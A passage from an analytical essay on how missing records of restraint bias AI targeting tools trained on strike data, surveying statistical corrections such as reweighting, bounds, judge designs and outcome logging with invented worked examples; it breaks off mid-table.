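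Successful restraint is easier to leave out of the record. In the same article, Houston Cantwell, a retired US pilot, recalls a night in 2010 when gunmen in an Afghan town fired on an Army convoy. He and his wingman decided not to bomb the buildings because they feared killing civilians and the gunfire was doing little damage. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. A strike record would include the gunship's attack but not the pilots' decision to withhold their bombs.

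In an invented example, a force strikes in 100 cases and waits in 100 similar ones, and each choice goes well 80 times. Striking and waiting are equally good here, so any difference between them in the data comes from outcomes the force did not log.

| What is missing from the log | Recorded success of strikes | Recorded success of waits | What looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | Neither |
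| Half the successful strikes | 40 of 60 (67%) | 80% | Waiting |
| Half the failed strikes | 80 of 90 (89%) | 80% | Striking |
| Three-quarters of the successful waits | 80% | 20 of 40 (50%) | Striking |
| Half the failed waits | 80% | 80 of 90 (89%) | Waiting |

A force that does not record its decisions to wait has no data for the third column and must assume a value. The bias can therefore favour either striking or waiting, but the two may not be equally common. The failures to detect civilians that Azmat Khan found in US assessments match the row for missing failed strikes, where the bias favours striking. Failing to record cases where waiting succeeded would also favour striking.

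### How the choice of label changes the direction

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the direction of the bias also depends on what developers train a model to predict. In its example, police search pedestrians who seem likely to be carrying something illegal, judging partly by behavior that nobody records. Biased officers need less suspicion to search Black pedestrians, so they search more Black people who are carrying nothing illegal. A model trained on the results predicts that searches of Black pedestrians will often find nothing. The more biased the officers were, the fewer searches of Black pedestrians the model recommends, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

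If developers train the model to predict whom the police searched, or assume that everyone else was carrying nothing, greater police bias has the opposite effect and leads the model to recommend more searches of Black people. Rambachan and Roth confirmed these patterns using New York police records of more than 350,000 searches, removing some to imitate different degrees of bias.

The same reasoning applies to targeting. Suppose 100 men in a district have identical files, but commanders have unrecorded tips about 20 of them. If 18 of those 20 are militants, and so are 24 of the other 80, the true rate of militants in the whole group is 42%.

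| What the model predicts | Cases used in training | If commanders struck only the 20 | If commanders struck all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a man was a militant | Men struck | 90% | 42% |
| Whether commanders struck him | All 100 men | 20% | 100% |
| Whether he was struck and a militant | All 100 men | 18% | 42% |

In the first row, careful selection again inflates the model's estimate. A model trained instead to copy the commanders' decisions reproduces their caution or recklessness.

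A model trained only on completed searches still tends to overestimate how many people are carrying something illegal, as Rambachan and Roth note, so bias reversal does not make a tool cautious overall. Their result also requires outcomes to be recorded accurately. If assessors record every man killed as a militant, both figures in the first row become 100%.

### Commanders learn from one-sided experience too

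A commander without software lacks the same comparison, and his experience may also make him underrate striking because of the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that people who get a bad result from something tend to try it less, so they have fewer chances to learn that they were unlucky. People who are lucky at first keep trying it, and later results correct their optimism.

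Denrell illustrates this with an action whose results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. If the first two average +1, the expected average of all 12 tries is about 0.17, but if they average −1, the expected average of all three tries is −2/3. Across all possible first results, the expected average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

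A commander whose first strikes in a district went badly might therefore order fewer and keep underrating them, much as a retrained model can. However, Denrell also proves that people overrate an action if they try it more after bad results, as a force might if it answered failed strikes with more strikes. Officers can also underrate waiting, since one who held off and then saw an attack may be less willing to wait next time, and so may never learn how often waiting works.

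Commanders can be wrong in these ways, so it would be unfair to judge a tool against a perfect decision-maker. Bruun and Bo note that bias affected military decisions long before AI. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, so some human biases may favor restraint.

But human experience is somewhat less one-sided than a strike record. Cantwell remembers the bombs he did not drop and what happened next, and he can tell other pilots. Different commanders also make different mistakes, while a model used by a whole force can repeat the same mistake everywhere.

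The lawyers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey argue in the Opinio Juris article that comparing software with error-prone humans also overlooks how the two work together. A tool may change what commanders notice and how long they think, so the useful comparison is between commanders with the tool and similar commanders without it.

### Facts that would decide between the two views

The most important fact about any particular tool is what its developers trained it to predict, and from which cases. If it only recognizes objects in annotated images, missing strike outcomes cannot have biased its labels, although it may still lead to more strikes by finding more targets. If it learned from strike records, investigators would need to know whether the data include rejected nominations and the results of waiting, and how often assessors missed that a strike had failed or had prevented an attack.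 They would also need to know whether the tool's screen shows commanders any option besides attack.

The most direct test would be to give similar nominations to commanders with and without the tool, then follow every case, including the people left alone. If commanders with the tool struck more often and got worse results, that would show the tool pushes them toward too many strikes. Investigators could then retrain it with the missing outcomes included to see whether their absence was the cause. If commanders with the tool struck no more often, or struck more often and got better results, the opposing view would be right about that tool.

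## The case that existing records can be corrected statistically

A trial that gave similar nominations to commanders with and without a tool would take months, and some of the outcomes it recorded would be deaths. Economists and statisticians have spent decades developing an easier approach, estimating the missing outcomes from records an organization already holds. If their methods worked on strike records, an analyst could remove much of the bias before anyone trained a tool. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from courts, banks and hospitals, so their usefulness in targeting depends on whether war meets the conditions each method requires.

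### Reweighting the strikes

Reweighting makes each recorded strike stand in for similar cases in which the force held back. The analyst first uses the files on all nominations to estimate how often commanders struck people with a given set of recorded facts X. Each strike then gets the weight

w = 1 / P(D = 1 | X),

where D = 1 now means that the force struck. If commanders struck one in four people of some kind, each of those strikes counts as four cases. The analyst then trains the model on the weighted strikes.

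In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, commanders struck 270 of the 600 people with strong signs of belonging to an armed group (type A) and 30 of the 400 with weak signs (type B). The weights are 600/270, or about 2.2, for type A and 400/30, or about 13.3, for type B. With these weights, the 216 good outcomes for type A count as 480 and the 21 for type B count as 280, for a total of 760 in 1,000, or 76%. The model predicted the same figure without weights. Its 18-point error remains because the recorded facts don't include the informants' tips.

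The method needs two conditions. The first is that the records omit nothing relevant, so that among people with the same recorded facts, the decision to strike is unrelated to how a strike would turn out. The second is overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of a strike. If a case had no chance of a strike, its weight would be one divided by zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to refuse never receive an outcome.

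Meeting one condition can break the other. Suppose the force starts recording tips and finds that commanders struck every type B person an informant had named and nobody else of that type. The tip is now part of X, so no important information is missing. But the chance of a strike is 1 for the 30 named people and 0 for the other 370, and no weight can make the first group represent the second.

If commanders had also struck 37 of those 370 people for reasons unrelated to the chance of success, each strike would represent ten people. If eight of those strikes had gone well, the estimate would be 80 good outcomes, compared with a true figure of 79. With only five such strikes, each would represent 74 people, and one chance success would change the group's estimated success rate by 20 percentage points.

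Schubert and colleagues tested reweighting on simulated patients. The simulated doctors chose whom to test based partly on the heart trace and partly on a clinical sign missing from the model's data. The unweighted model scored 0.378 at ranking untested patients, which is worse than chance, and weights based on the trace alone did not change the score. Weights based on each patient's true chance of being tested, which depended on both the trace and the missing sign, raised it to 0.638.

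Schubert and colleagues used the hidden sign only to calculate the weights, so the repaired model still made its predictions from the trace alone. An intelligence agency could similarly use informants' reports to weight the training cases without putting those reports into the tool. It would have to know which reports each commander had seen, and overlap would still have to hold.

Schubert and colleagues got the same score of 0.638 in another way, by training only on the kind of disease that shows on the trace. The equivalent in targeting would be to train a program to recognize rocket launchers rather than predict whether strikes succeed.

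Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, also found little benefit from weights based on recorded facts. They took 10,459 real home loans, simulated ten loan officers who could see information missing from the data, and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers would have refused. Models with the weights did about as well as models with no correction.

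Theoretical work has not removed the need for the two conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, in a draft from October 2026, assumes both, including a strict form of overlap, to derive exact values for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. When it drops restrictions on how cases were selected, it derives a range of possible values instead.

### Learning from what experts always refuse

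De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a way to fill in the cases where overlap fails. The analyst trains a model to predict the human decision and uses it to find cases in which the experts would almost never act, say less than 5% of the time. The analyst assumes that the experts are right about those cases, records their refusal as the true answer, and adds the cases to those with real outcomes. Reweighting can then handle the remaining cases.

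One test of this method used data on 47,305 children from calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, an outcome known only for reports that staff had investigated. Adding the reports that staff had confidently declined to investigate did not change the model's overall performance, probably because there were few of them.

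De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that staff investigated only the clearest cases and were always right to refuse the others. An ordinary model did badly on the refused cases, and the added answers repaired it. Testing the model only on investigated cases did not reveal the fault. Checking a targeting tool against past strikes could also miss such a fault. However, the repair worked partly because the staff's refusals were always right in the altered data.

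In the example of 1,000 nominations, commanders struck 7.5% of type B people, so a cutoff of 5% would change nothing. A cutoff of 10% would count all 370 unstruck type B people as failed strikes. The estimated success rate would drop from 70% to about 5% (21 in 400). This is below the true rate of 25%, but it would lead the force to the right decision, to wait.

Looking for consistent refusals, rather than copying every decision, filters out one-off mistakes but can't filter out a standing rule. If a government forbids strikes across a border, every target nominated beyond it is refused, and the model would learn that people there make bad targets. It might keep advising against those strikes after the rule had changed.

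The method fails if the experts share a mistake. In simulations that varied the bias shared among experts, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that a later version of the approach did best under selective labels in every case except its known failure mode. An army trains its analysts together and gives them the same doctrine, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who learned separately. The method also cannot correct the records for people whom commanders nearly always strike. Those records lack the outcomes of waiting, and treating the commanders' agreement as proof that waiting would have failed is circular.

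### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced contraction, a method that compares a model with human judges without guessing at the missing outcomes. The analyst takes the defendants released by the most lenient judge, ranks them by the model's predicted risk, and removes the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Everyone who remains was released, so their outcomes are known, and the analyst can count the failures and compare them with the stricter judge's.

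Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, the strict judge releases 70 of 100, and 14 of the strict judge's 70 fail to appear or commit a crime. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 20 whom the model ranks as riskiest. If only 10 of the remaining 70 failed to appear or committed a crime, the model's ranking produced a better result than the strict judge's decisions at the same release rate. This comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants.

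Bail research of this kind produced some of the best-known evidence in favor of algorithms. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that following its algorithm could cut crime by up to about a quarter with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by about two-fifths with no increase in crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations.

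For strikes, the analyst would start with the headquarters that strikes most often. Suppose it receives 100 nominations and strikes 60, and 18 of those strikes go badly. A more cautious headquarters receives 100 similar nominations and strikes 40, of which 10 go badly. The analyst removes the 20 strikes that the tool ranks worst from the first headquarters' 60 and finds that six of the remaining 40 went badly. At the cautious headquarters' strike rate, selecting strikes with the tool would have led to six that went badly, compared with the officers' ten.

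This is a real result, and a force could obtain it from strike records alone if it knew how many nominations each headquarters had received. But it covers only the strikes that went ahead. Detained defendants can add few failures to the count, whereas the 20 people the tool would have spared would still be free and could add more. Of the 20 strikes on them, 12 went badly and eight went well. If waiting would have gone well in 15 of those cases, the stricter policy is much better than striking. If waiting would have gone well in only five, the policy is worse. Contraction cannot show how many would have gone well.

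Contraction also tests the tool only as a veto on strikes that a commander had already approved. He chose those 60 using everything he knew, including anything that was not in the file. A tool choosing by itself from all 100 nominations might pick some of the 40 he turned down, and nobody knows how those strikes would have gone. The six failures are therefore weak evidence of how such a tool would perform.

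### Similar cases, different officers

When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can go further than contraction. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) describe a hypothetical, supremely lenient judge who releases nearly everyone. Because she receives a random share of defendants, the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges would detain. No judge in their New York City data is that lenient, so they looked at how misconduct rates change as release rates rise among the more lenient judges, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

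They used the result to correct a risk score for both the missing outcomes and racial bias. The ordinary score rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants who were equally prone to misconduct. The corrected score removed that gap and reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 12.1%.

An operations center with rotating duty officers might allow something similar. Suppose two officers each receive 100 nominations from the same queue, depending only on who is on shift. One strikes 60, and 42 strikes go well (70%). The other strikes 20, and 18 go well (90%). Success falls by 20 points as the strike rate rises by 40, so a straight line through these two points predicts 50% success if the force struck every nominee. But that prediction extrapolates from a strike rate of 60% to 100%, and the trend may not stay linear over that range. New York judges release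 most defendants, so estimates for them require much less extrapolation.

Chen and colleagues get at the same quantity differently, by treating the decision-maker as an instrument. In statistics, an instrument is something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. With two officers, their formula comes down to dividing the difference in good strikes by the difference in strikes:

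(42 − 18) / (60 − 20) = 24 / 40 = 60%.

The busier officer's 40 extra strikes went well 60% of the time. To treat that as the success rate of strikes on everyone, Chen and colleagues need a further assumption about the information that officers have and the data lack. They consider this assumption very strong and often implausible. It holds, for instance, if what sways the officers has nothing to do with what makes strikes succeed, but an officer who acts on a good tip violates that condition. It also holds if every officer responds to the hidden information in the same additive way, which isn't the case when officers trust informants to different degrees.

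The two methods give 50% and 60% from the same records, and neither figure measures the results of waiting. If the force had also recorded how its waits turned out, it could compare all 100 of each officer's cases. Suppose 34 of the busier officer's 40 waits went well, and 68 of the quieter officer's 80. Then 76 of the busier officer's cases ended well overall, compared with 86 of the quieter officer's. This comparison requires a fair division of the nominations between the officers, but no trend line or assumption about hidden information.

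Even so, the difference need not come from the number of strikes. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which three judges decide whether people were negligent. The one who finds against people most often, in 59% of cases, finds against 95% of the negligent and only 5% of the careful. The one who does so least often, in 51% of cases, finds against 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful. A researcher who sees only the overall rates would take the first judge for the harshest, although careful people are safest in front of him. Duty officers could differ in the same way. If the officer who strikes less also identifies militants better, the ten extra good outcomes would partly reflect his skill. (Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation does not require judges to differ only in leniency, though it does require enough variation among them.)

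Comparing commanders in different theaters of war would be much worse, because they do not draw from the same pool of cases. One may face isolated camps in a desert and another a crowded city. Suppose the desert commander strikes 60% of nominations with 90% success, and the city commander strikes 20% with 60% success. Extending a straight line through those two points gives a 120% success rate for striking every nomination. That error is easy to spot because the figure is impossible, but a less extreme pair of theaters would produce a believable number that was just as meaningless.

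A commander can also affect the outcome in ways other than choosing to strike, whereas a judge has little influence on what a released defendant does next. The commander picks the weapon and the hour, and his own staff may write the battle damage assessment. Two commanders could therefore have different recorded success rates against identical targets.

Comparing duty officers within one operations center avoids most of these difficulties, provided that nobody saves the hard cases for a particular officer and that day and night shifts see similar targets. A force could try this only if it had kept the rejected nominations and the name of the officer who decided each one.

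### What the records can establish without assumptions

Analysts who can't defend a single figure can instead calculate bounds, which give a wide but defensible range. The approach dates to work by the economist Charles Manski around 1990, and it produced the earlier range of 36 to 96 valid targets among 100 nominations.

In the example of 1,000 nominations, 237 of the 300 strikes went well. If strikes on the other 700 people would all have failed, striking everyone would succeed in 237 cases, and if they would all have worked, in 937. The range for waiting can be calculated the same way if the force logged its 700 waits and 595 went well. The outcome of waiting is unknown for the 300 people it struck, so waiting in every case would go well between 595 and 895 times.

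| Policy | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike everyone | 23.7% | 93.7% | 58% |
| Wait in every case, with waits logged | 59.5% | 89.5% | 85% |
| Wait in every case, with no waits logged | 0% | 100% | 85% |

The ranges for striking and waiting overlap, so the data alone cannot show which is better. This would be true of any record, however large or lopsided, because the unobserved outcome in every case might have equaled the observed one, which would make striking and waiting equally good.

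A modest assumption can change this. Suppose the analysts who reviewed the 700 unstruck people are confident that no more than half of strikes on them would have gone well. (The true share in the example is 49%.) Striking everyone could then achieve at most 237 + 350 = 587 good outcomes, or 58.7%, just below the 59.5% that waiting is certain to achieve. Waiting is therefore better, and this conclusion depends on one number that a critic can examine. Without the logged waits, no assumption about strikes could have settled the question.

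Chen and colleagues give a general formula for this. Let *a* and *b* be the lowest and highest chance of success that anyone considers possible for an unstruck case. For each officer, the lower limit is the share of nominations he struck successfully plus *a* times the share he did not strike. The upper limit uses *b* in place of *a*. If the officers receive similar cases, the true figure must lie within every officer's limits, so the analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

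With a = 0 and b = 1, the busier duty officer's record puts the success rate of striking everyone between 42% and 82%. The quieter officer's record gives 18% to 98%, which doesn't narrow that range. For waiting, the quieter officer's record gives the narrower range, 68% to 88%. The ranges for striking and waiting still overlap between 68% and 82%. If a third officer struck 90 of 100 similar nominations and 55 of those strikes went well, the range for striking would shrink to between 55% and 65%, entirely below the range for waiting. Records can therefore be used to rank the two actions without guessing the missing outcomes, provided that officers strike at very different rates, cases are divided fairly among them and the results of waiting are recorded.

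Some decisions can be justified even when the missing outcomes could fall anywhere in a wide range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers an algorithm already in use that treats two groups of people differently. When the data show that this algorithm is not the best available compromise between accuracy and fairness, the paper constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result covers only one measure of accuracy and one of fairness. Nobody appears to have derived an equivalent rule for targeting, one that beats the current tool for every possible value of the missing outcomes.

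### Training for the worst case

Although a tool usually has to give a definite answer, bounds can still be used to train it. Chen and colleagues choose the model whose error rate would be lowest if the missing outcomes took the values least favorable to it. For yes-or-no predictions, their rule predicts yes if the range of probabilities for a case extends further above 50% than below it, and no if it extends further below. On their loan data, this beat both the uncorrected model and their own exact formula, even when the formula's assumption was true. They think the exact formula did worse because it divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate.

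This rule would be dangerous if applied to targeting without changes. In the example, 21 of the 400 type B people are known successes and nine are known failures, so the success rate for the type could be anywhere from 5.25% to 97.75%. That range extends 47.75 points above 50% and 44.75 below, so the rule predicts that strikes on type B people will succeed, even though 370 of the 400 outcomes are unknown.

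The rule treats a wrongly predicted success and a wrongly predicted failure as equally bad. That is reasonable for counting errors but hard to justify for deciding whether to bomb people. If the force counted a wrongly predicted success as twice as bad, the prediction would change. "Worst case" here means the worst case for the model's error rate, so someone still has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

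Valdrighi and colleagues developed a version for models that developers retrain again and again. For accepted cases, the model learns from the real outcome in the usual way. For refused cases, the developer supplies a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of a good outcome. The training penalty is then

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where ℓ₀ is the penalty if the outcome was bad, ℓ₁ is the penalty if it was good, and Δ is ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. This is never less than the average penalty the model would really incur, for any true chance between l and u. A model that keeps it low cannot do too badly whatever the hidden outcomes are.

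The lender in Proposition 3.1 shows what this achieves. Ordinary retraining drove θ, the model's one adjustable number, to its limit B, when the right value was 0. With no knowledge of the refused applicants (l = 0 and u = 1), the new penalty for each of them simplifies to ℓ₀ + ℓ₁, and the total is

0.9[log(1 + e^θ) + log(1 + e^(−θ))] + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

Its slope is 1.9σ(θ) − 1, which is zero when σ(θ) = 1/1.9, so θ is about 0.105. With B at 5, the old model wrongly gave refused applicants only a 0.7% chance of repaying. The training raises this to 47%, much closer to the 50% that the model would assign with full data. But 47% is still below the lender's cutoff of 50%, so no decision changes, and the lender still refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

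Under conditions that Valdrighi and colleagues state, retraining with full data would settle on some value of θ. They prove that retraining with the worst-case penalty eventually stays within κ / (1 − η) of that value. Here κ is the largest gap that the missing labels can open in one round, and η, a number below 1, measures how much of an earlier error each round carries forward. If κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the model ends up no more than 0.2 away. The researchers do not prove that it settles, so it may keep moving within that distance.

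The gap κ shrinks when there are fewer refusals or when the limits l and u are closer together. To narrow the limits, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose a change of one unit in the recorded facts can alter the chance by at most 0.15. If a refused applicant is half a unit away from an accepted applicant who repays with probability 0.6, the refused applicant's chance must lie between 0.525 and 0.675. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, the average gap between the limits fell to about 0.08. The method came closer than any rival to a model with access to every outcome, and its error barely changed when they set the 0.15 figure 50% too high or too low.

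That assumption suits lending better than targeting. A house full of fighters and a house full of children can look nearly identical in a file, so a small difference in the recorded facts may accompany a large difference in the outcome. The accepted cases are also less trustworthy, because commanders chose the type B strikes using tips that were never recorded. Tight limits around the observed 70% would exclude the true 25%, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

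An analyst also cannot learn from accepted cases alone how quickly chances change. Valdrighi and colleagues say so, and in one experiment they estimated this rate from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A bank can collect such a sample by making a few random loans, but a military force would have to strike people at random, which is unlawful.

### Enemies adapt, and cases affect each other

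Every method so far assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Valdrighi and colleagues do allow people to respond to the model, as when loan applicants change their finances to win approval, but their guarantee holds only if a small change in the model produces only a small change in how people behave. They acknowledge that a fixed cutoff can break this condition.

Statistical correction assumes that a pattern of behavior keeps the same meaning over time, and an armed group has a strong incentive to break that assumption. Suppose a tool flags any truck that makes the same night journey three times in a week, and fighters discover this and stop at two. The trucks that still make three journeys may then belong mostly to bakers, and strikes on them would hit civilians even though the strike record shows a long run of successes. Reweighting that record would only give the old successes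 more influence, and limits taken from it would be too optimistic. The method of Valdrighi and colleagues can widen the limits to allow for changing behavior, but the developer must supply a figure for how quickly behavior changes and cannot estimate it from accepted cases either.

Strikes also change the outcomes of other cases, as when a commander's death alters what his deputy does. Chen and colleagues treat cases as independent draws from one population, and the other methods need a similar assumption. Ten men in one network can be divided into those struck and those left alone in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Each man's outcome could differ under every division, and the force will see the outcomes of only one.

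An analyst could avoid this problem by treating a whole network, or a whole district for a month, as a single case. The outcomes would then include the revenge attacks and the negotiations. But 1,000 nominations might shrink to 20 or 30 cases, too few to learn much from with any of these methods. A strike in one district can also still drive fighters into the next.

Even with full data, retraining would settle on the model that best predicts outcomes in conditions that the model itself has helped to create. Valdrighi and colleagues note that such a stable model can be far from the best one. A targeting tool could predict the results of strikes very accurately in a war that its own recommendations had made longer, and retraining would give its developers no reason to change it.

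## The case that only new records can fill the gap

Most statistical corrections need data that armed forces delete or never collect. Nobody can go back to 2019 and watch a man whom analysts dropped as a target that year. If old strike data cannot be corrected, a force that wants a tool to learn about restraint has to start recording what it now discards and let the entries build up.

Nobody appears to have published a design for such a log in targeting. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, 2025), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, comes closest. It suggests tracking civilian harm by recording the weapon, the type of target, the circumstances of the attack, the infrastructure damaged and the civilian harm that planners expected beforehand. All these fields describe attacks that took place, but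 the last one stores a forecast next to the result. When a force decides to wait, it could likewise record what it expects to happen and, later, what did.

### What a usable log would contain

The log would need an entry for every nomination, including those that never get past an analyst's desk. For the man suspected of moving weapons, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What it supplies |
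|---|---|---|
| Nomination | His file as it stood on 3 March, including an informant's tip | A record of the case even if nobody strikes |
| Options considered | Strike that night, watch for 48 hours, or ask local police to arrest him | The alternatives that were open |
| Decision and reason | Watch, because the tip came from a business rival | Information that the rest of the file lacks |
| Follow-up period | 30 days | The same window for every case |
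| Result | No attack, no civilian deaths, seen selling door hinges | The outcome of waiting |

The nomination field captures the missing rejections, as long as staff open the entry before anyone decides on the nomination. If they open it afterwards, the weakest leads will be missing from the records, as rejected nominations reportedly were in Israel. The follow-up and result fields capture the unlogged alternatives. No field can supply the unobservable comparison, because the entry cannot show what a strike on 3 March would have done.

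The other two fields make estimates of that comparison more believable. If the force held off because no aircraft was free, the reason had nothing to do with the man himself, so his case probably resembles those in which aircraft were available and the force struck. If the force held off because the tip looked doubtful, his case differs from the strikes, and an analyst should not treat the two as alike. The list of options shows whether capture was possible, which matters because it makes no sense to compare a strike with the capture of a man whom no patrol could reach.

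Assessors have to follow every case for the same length of time. If they study each strike for two days but watch the people left alone until something happens, some of those people will eventually carry out attacks that count against waiting, while a revenge attack three weeks after a strike will not count against striking. If the force waits and then strikes on day ten, assessors should still record the result under the decision to wait, because part of the value of waiting is that the force can strike later.

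A force that waits will lose track of some people. If it waits in 700 cases, loses track of the person in 100 of them and sees 510 of the other 600 go well, then waiting worked in 510 to 610 cases, or 73% to 87%. Leaving out the missing cases would give a single figure of 85%, which is right only if waiting worked as often in those cases as in the rest.

### Learning by waiting

A log cannot fill the gap where commanders always make the same choice. If they strike every man they see carrying a rocket launcher, no entry will show what happens when they hold off. Lenders can get around the same problem by accepting a few applicants they would normally refuse.

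Wei works out how far a lender should go. Suppose lending is profitable when the repayment rate is above 70%, and two of the first three borrowers have repaid. The estimated repayment rate is 67%, so the next loan has an expected loss of 0.033. A lender considering only that loan would refuse it.

One more repayment, however, would raise the estimate to three out of four, or 75%, and each later loan would then have an expected profit of 0.05. If the lender values each loan 1% less than the one before it, those profits are worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 in total. The lender has a two in three chance of getting them, and they start one loan later, so they add 0.99 × 2/3 × 5 = 3.3 to the value of making the loan today, which is a hundred times the expected loss. If the borrower defaults, the estimate falls to 50% and the lender can stop.

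Wei proves that the best policy for such a lender is a cutoff that starts lenient and tightens toward c as results come in. Once the estimate falls below the cutoff, the lender refuses everyone and learns nothing more. If the lender instead cares about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting an applicant, however bad the record looks. Wei also describes earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a lender with a rigid cutoff may never collect the data it needs to find a better one.

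Applying this directly to targeting would mean unlawful experimental strikes. But where commanders nearly always strike, they lack results for waiting, so experimenting means holding off more often. Suppose strikes on one kind of target go well 80% of the time, and the force has recorded only four waits, three of which went well. Waiting looks slightly worse, at 75%. Two more good results would raise that to five out of six, or 83%. If the success rate recorded so far is used to estimate the chance that each new wait goes well, the chance of getting both is 3/4 × 4/5 = 60%.

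The first extra wait loses an expected 0.05 good outcomes. If it goes well, the estimates for waiting and striking are equal, so the second wait has no expected loss. If both go well, the force switches to waiting, and the chance of a good outcome rises by 3.3 percentage points in every later case. Averaged over the 60% chance of success, that is a gain of 0.02 good outcomes per case, so the experiment makes up its expected loss after three cases. Wei's proofs do not cover this example, because his lender sees no outcome after refusing a loan.

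Choosing an exploratory wait over an exploratory strike also shifts the danger from the target and anyone near him to the people he might attack, such as soldiers at a checkpoint or families in the next village, none of whom agreed to take part. A strike is irreversible, but the force can often end a wait early if the danger grows.

Much of the missing data could be collected without an experiment. In the example of 1,000 nominations, commanders waited 700 times, including 330 times for people with strong signs of belonging to an armed group. Logging those cases would supply 700 results without changing any decision. Waiting as an experiment would add information only for the kinds of target that commanders almost always strike.

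### What a force could randomize

The least risky thing to randomize is the choice of whom to follow up. Watching all 700 people for 30 days would take 21,000 days of surveillance. Watching 100 of them, chosen at random, would take 3,000 days and still allow an estimate of the success rate of waiting to within about seven percentage points. The choice would have to be random because analysts would otherwise watch the people who worried them most.

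A force could also randomize observation time. When a commander considers it acceptable either to strike now or to watch for another day, a lottery could decide. The targets struck immediately and those watched longer would then be similar on average, even in tips that nobody wrote down, which reweighting old records cannot achieve.

The law of war limits this idea. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis include among its basic rules a duty to take all feasible precautions in an attack. If another day of watching would show whether a house holds a family, and the force can wait, the law may already require the delay. A lottery would also be wrong if an enemy attack seemed hours away. It could therefore be used only in a fairly narrow group of cases, and the results might not apply to others.

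A second review may be easier to defend. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, notes that under US policy, red teams (groups that challenge a plan from outside) were meant to help prevent mistaken identification. If there are too few reviewers for every nomination, drawing lots is a fair way to assign them and also creates a comparison group.

Suppose the draw assigns a second review to 100 of 200 nominations. Among the 100 without one, the force strikes 60 people and 74 cases go well. Among the 100 with one, it strikes 45 people and 80 cases go well. If the reviews changed the results only by stopping strikes, then 15 fewer strikes produced six more good outcomes. If reviewers also changed the weapon or the hour, the reviews still helped, but we could not attribute the improvement to fewer strikes alone.

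With groups this small, a gap of six could easily be luck. The force would need about 770 nominations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The groups would also have to be independent, which they would not be if a strike on a man in one group provoked his cousin in the other.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Once someone is dead, no experiment can show what would have happened if others had waited, but experts can estimate it. Doctors have made such estimates on a large scale for comatose cardiac-arrest patients. When these patients die after doctors withdraw life support, their deaths can seem to confirm that they would never have woken. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) call this a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* and warn that it can keep both doctors and researchers too pessimistic.

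They recruited 38 specialists from several countries to review 1,431 patients who had died in this way, or from organ failure or another arrest. For each patient, three or four specialists met by video, saw the records, scans and brain recordings, and asked questions. Each specialist then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%.

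Every expert put the chance of recovery below 1% for 518 patients (36%) and at 1% or more for 227 (16%). The experts disagreed about whether the chance reached 1% for the remaining 686, nearly half. For 86% of all patients, every expert put the chance below 10%.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen and colleagues, August 2026) used these estimates to train prediction models. Its data cover 2,497 patients. The outcome was known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered and 342 did not. It could not be known for the other 1,429, because doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them and 562 had suffered organ failure or another arrest. The researchers averaged three to five expert estimates for each of these 1,429 patients.

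The training penalty had two parts:

penalty = error on known outcomes + λ × (average squared gap between the model and the experts).

With λ at 0, the model ignored the experts, and a larger λ pulled it toward them. The researchers could also give extra weight to patients known to have done badly, which pushed all the predictions down. They compared these settings:

| Neural network | Weight on poor outcomes | λ | Ranking of known cases (1 is perfect) | Squared error on known cases | Average gap from experts |
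|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 1 | 0 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate pull | 8 | 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong pull | 32 | 4 | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

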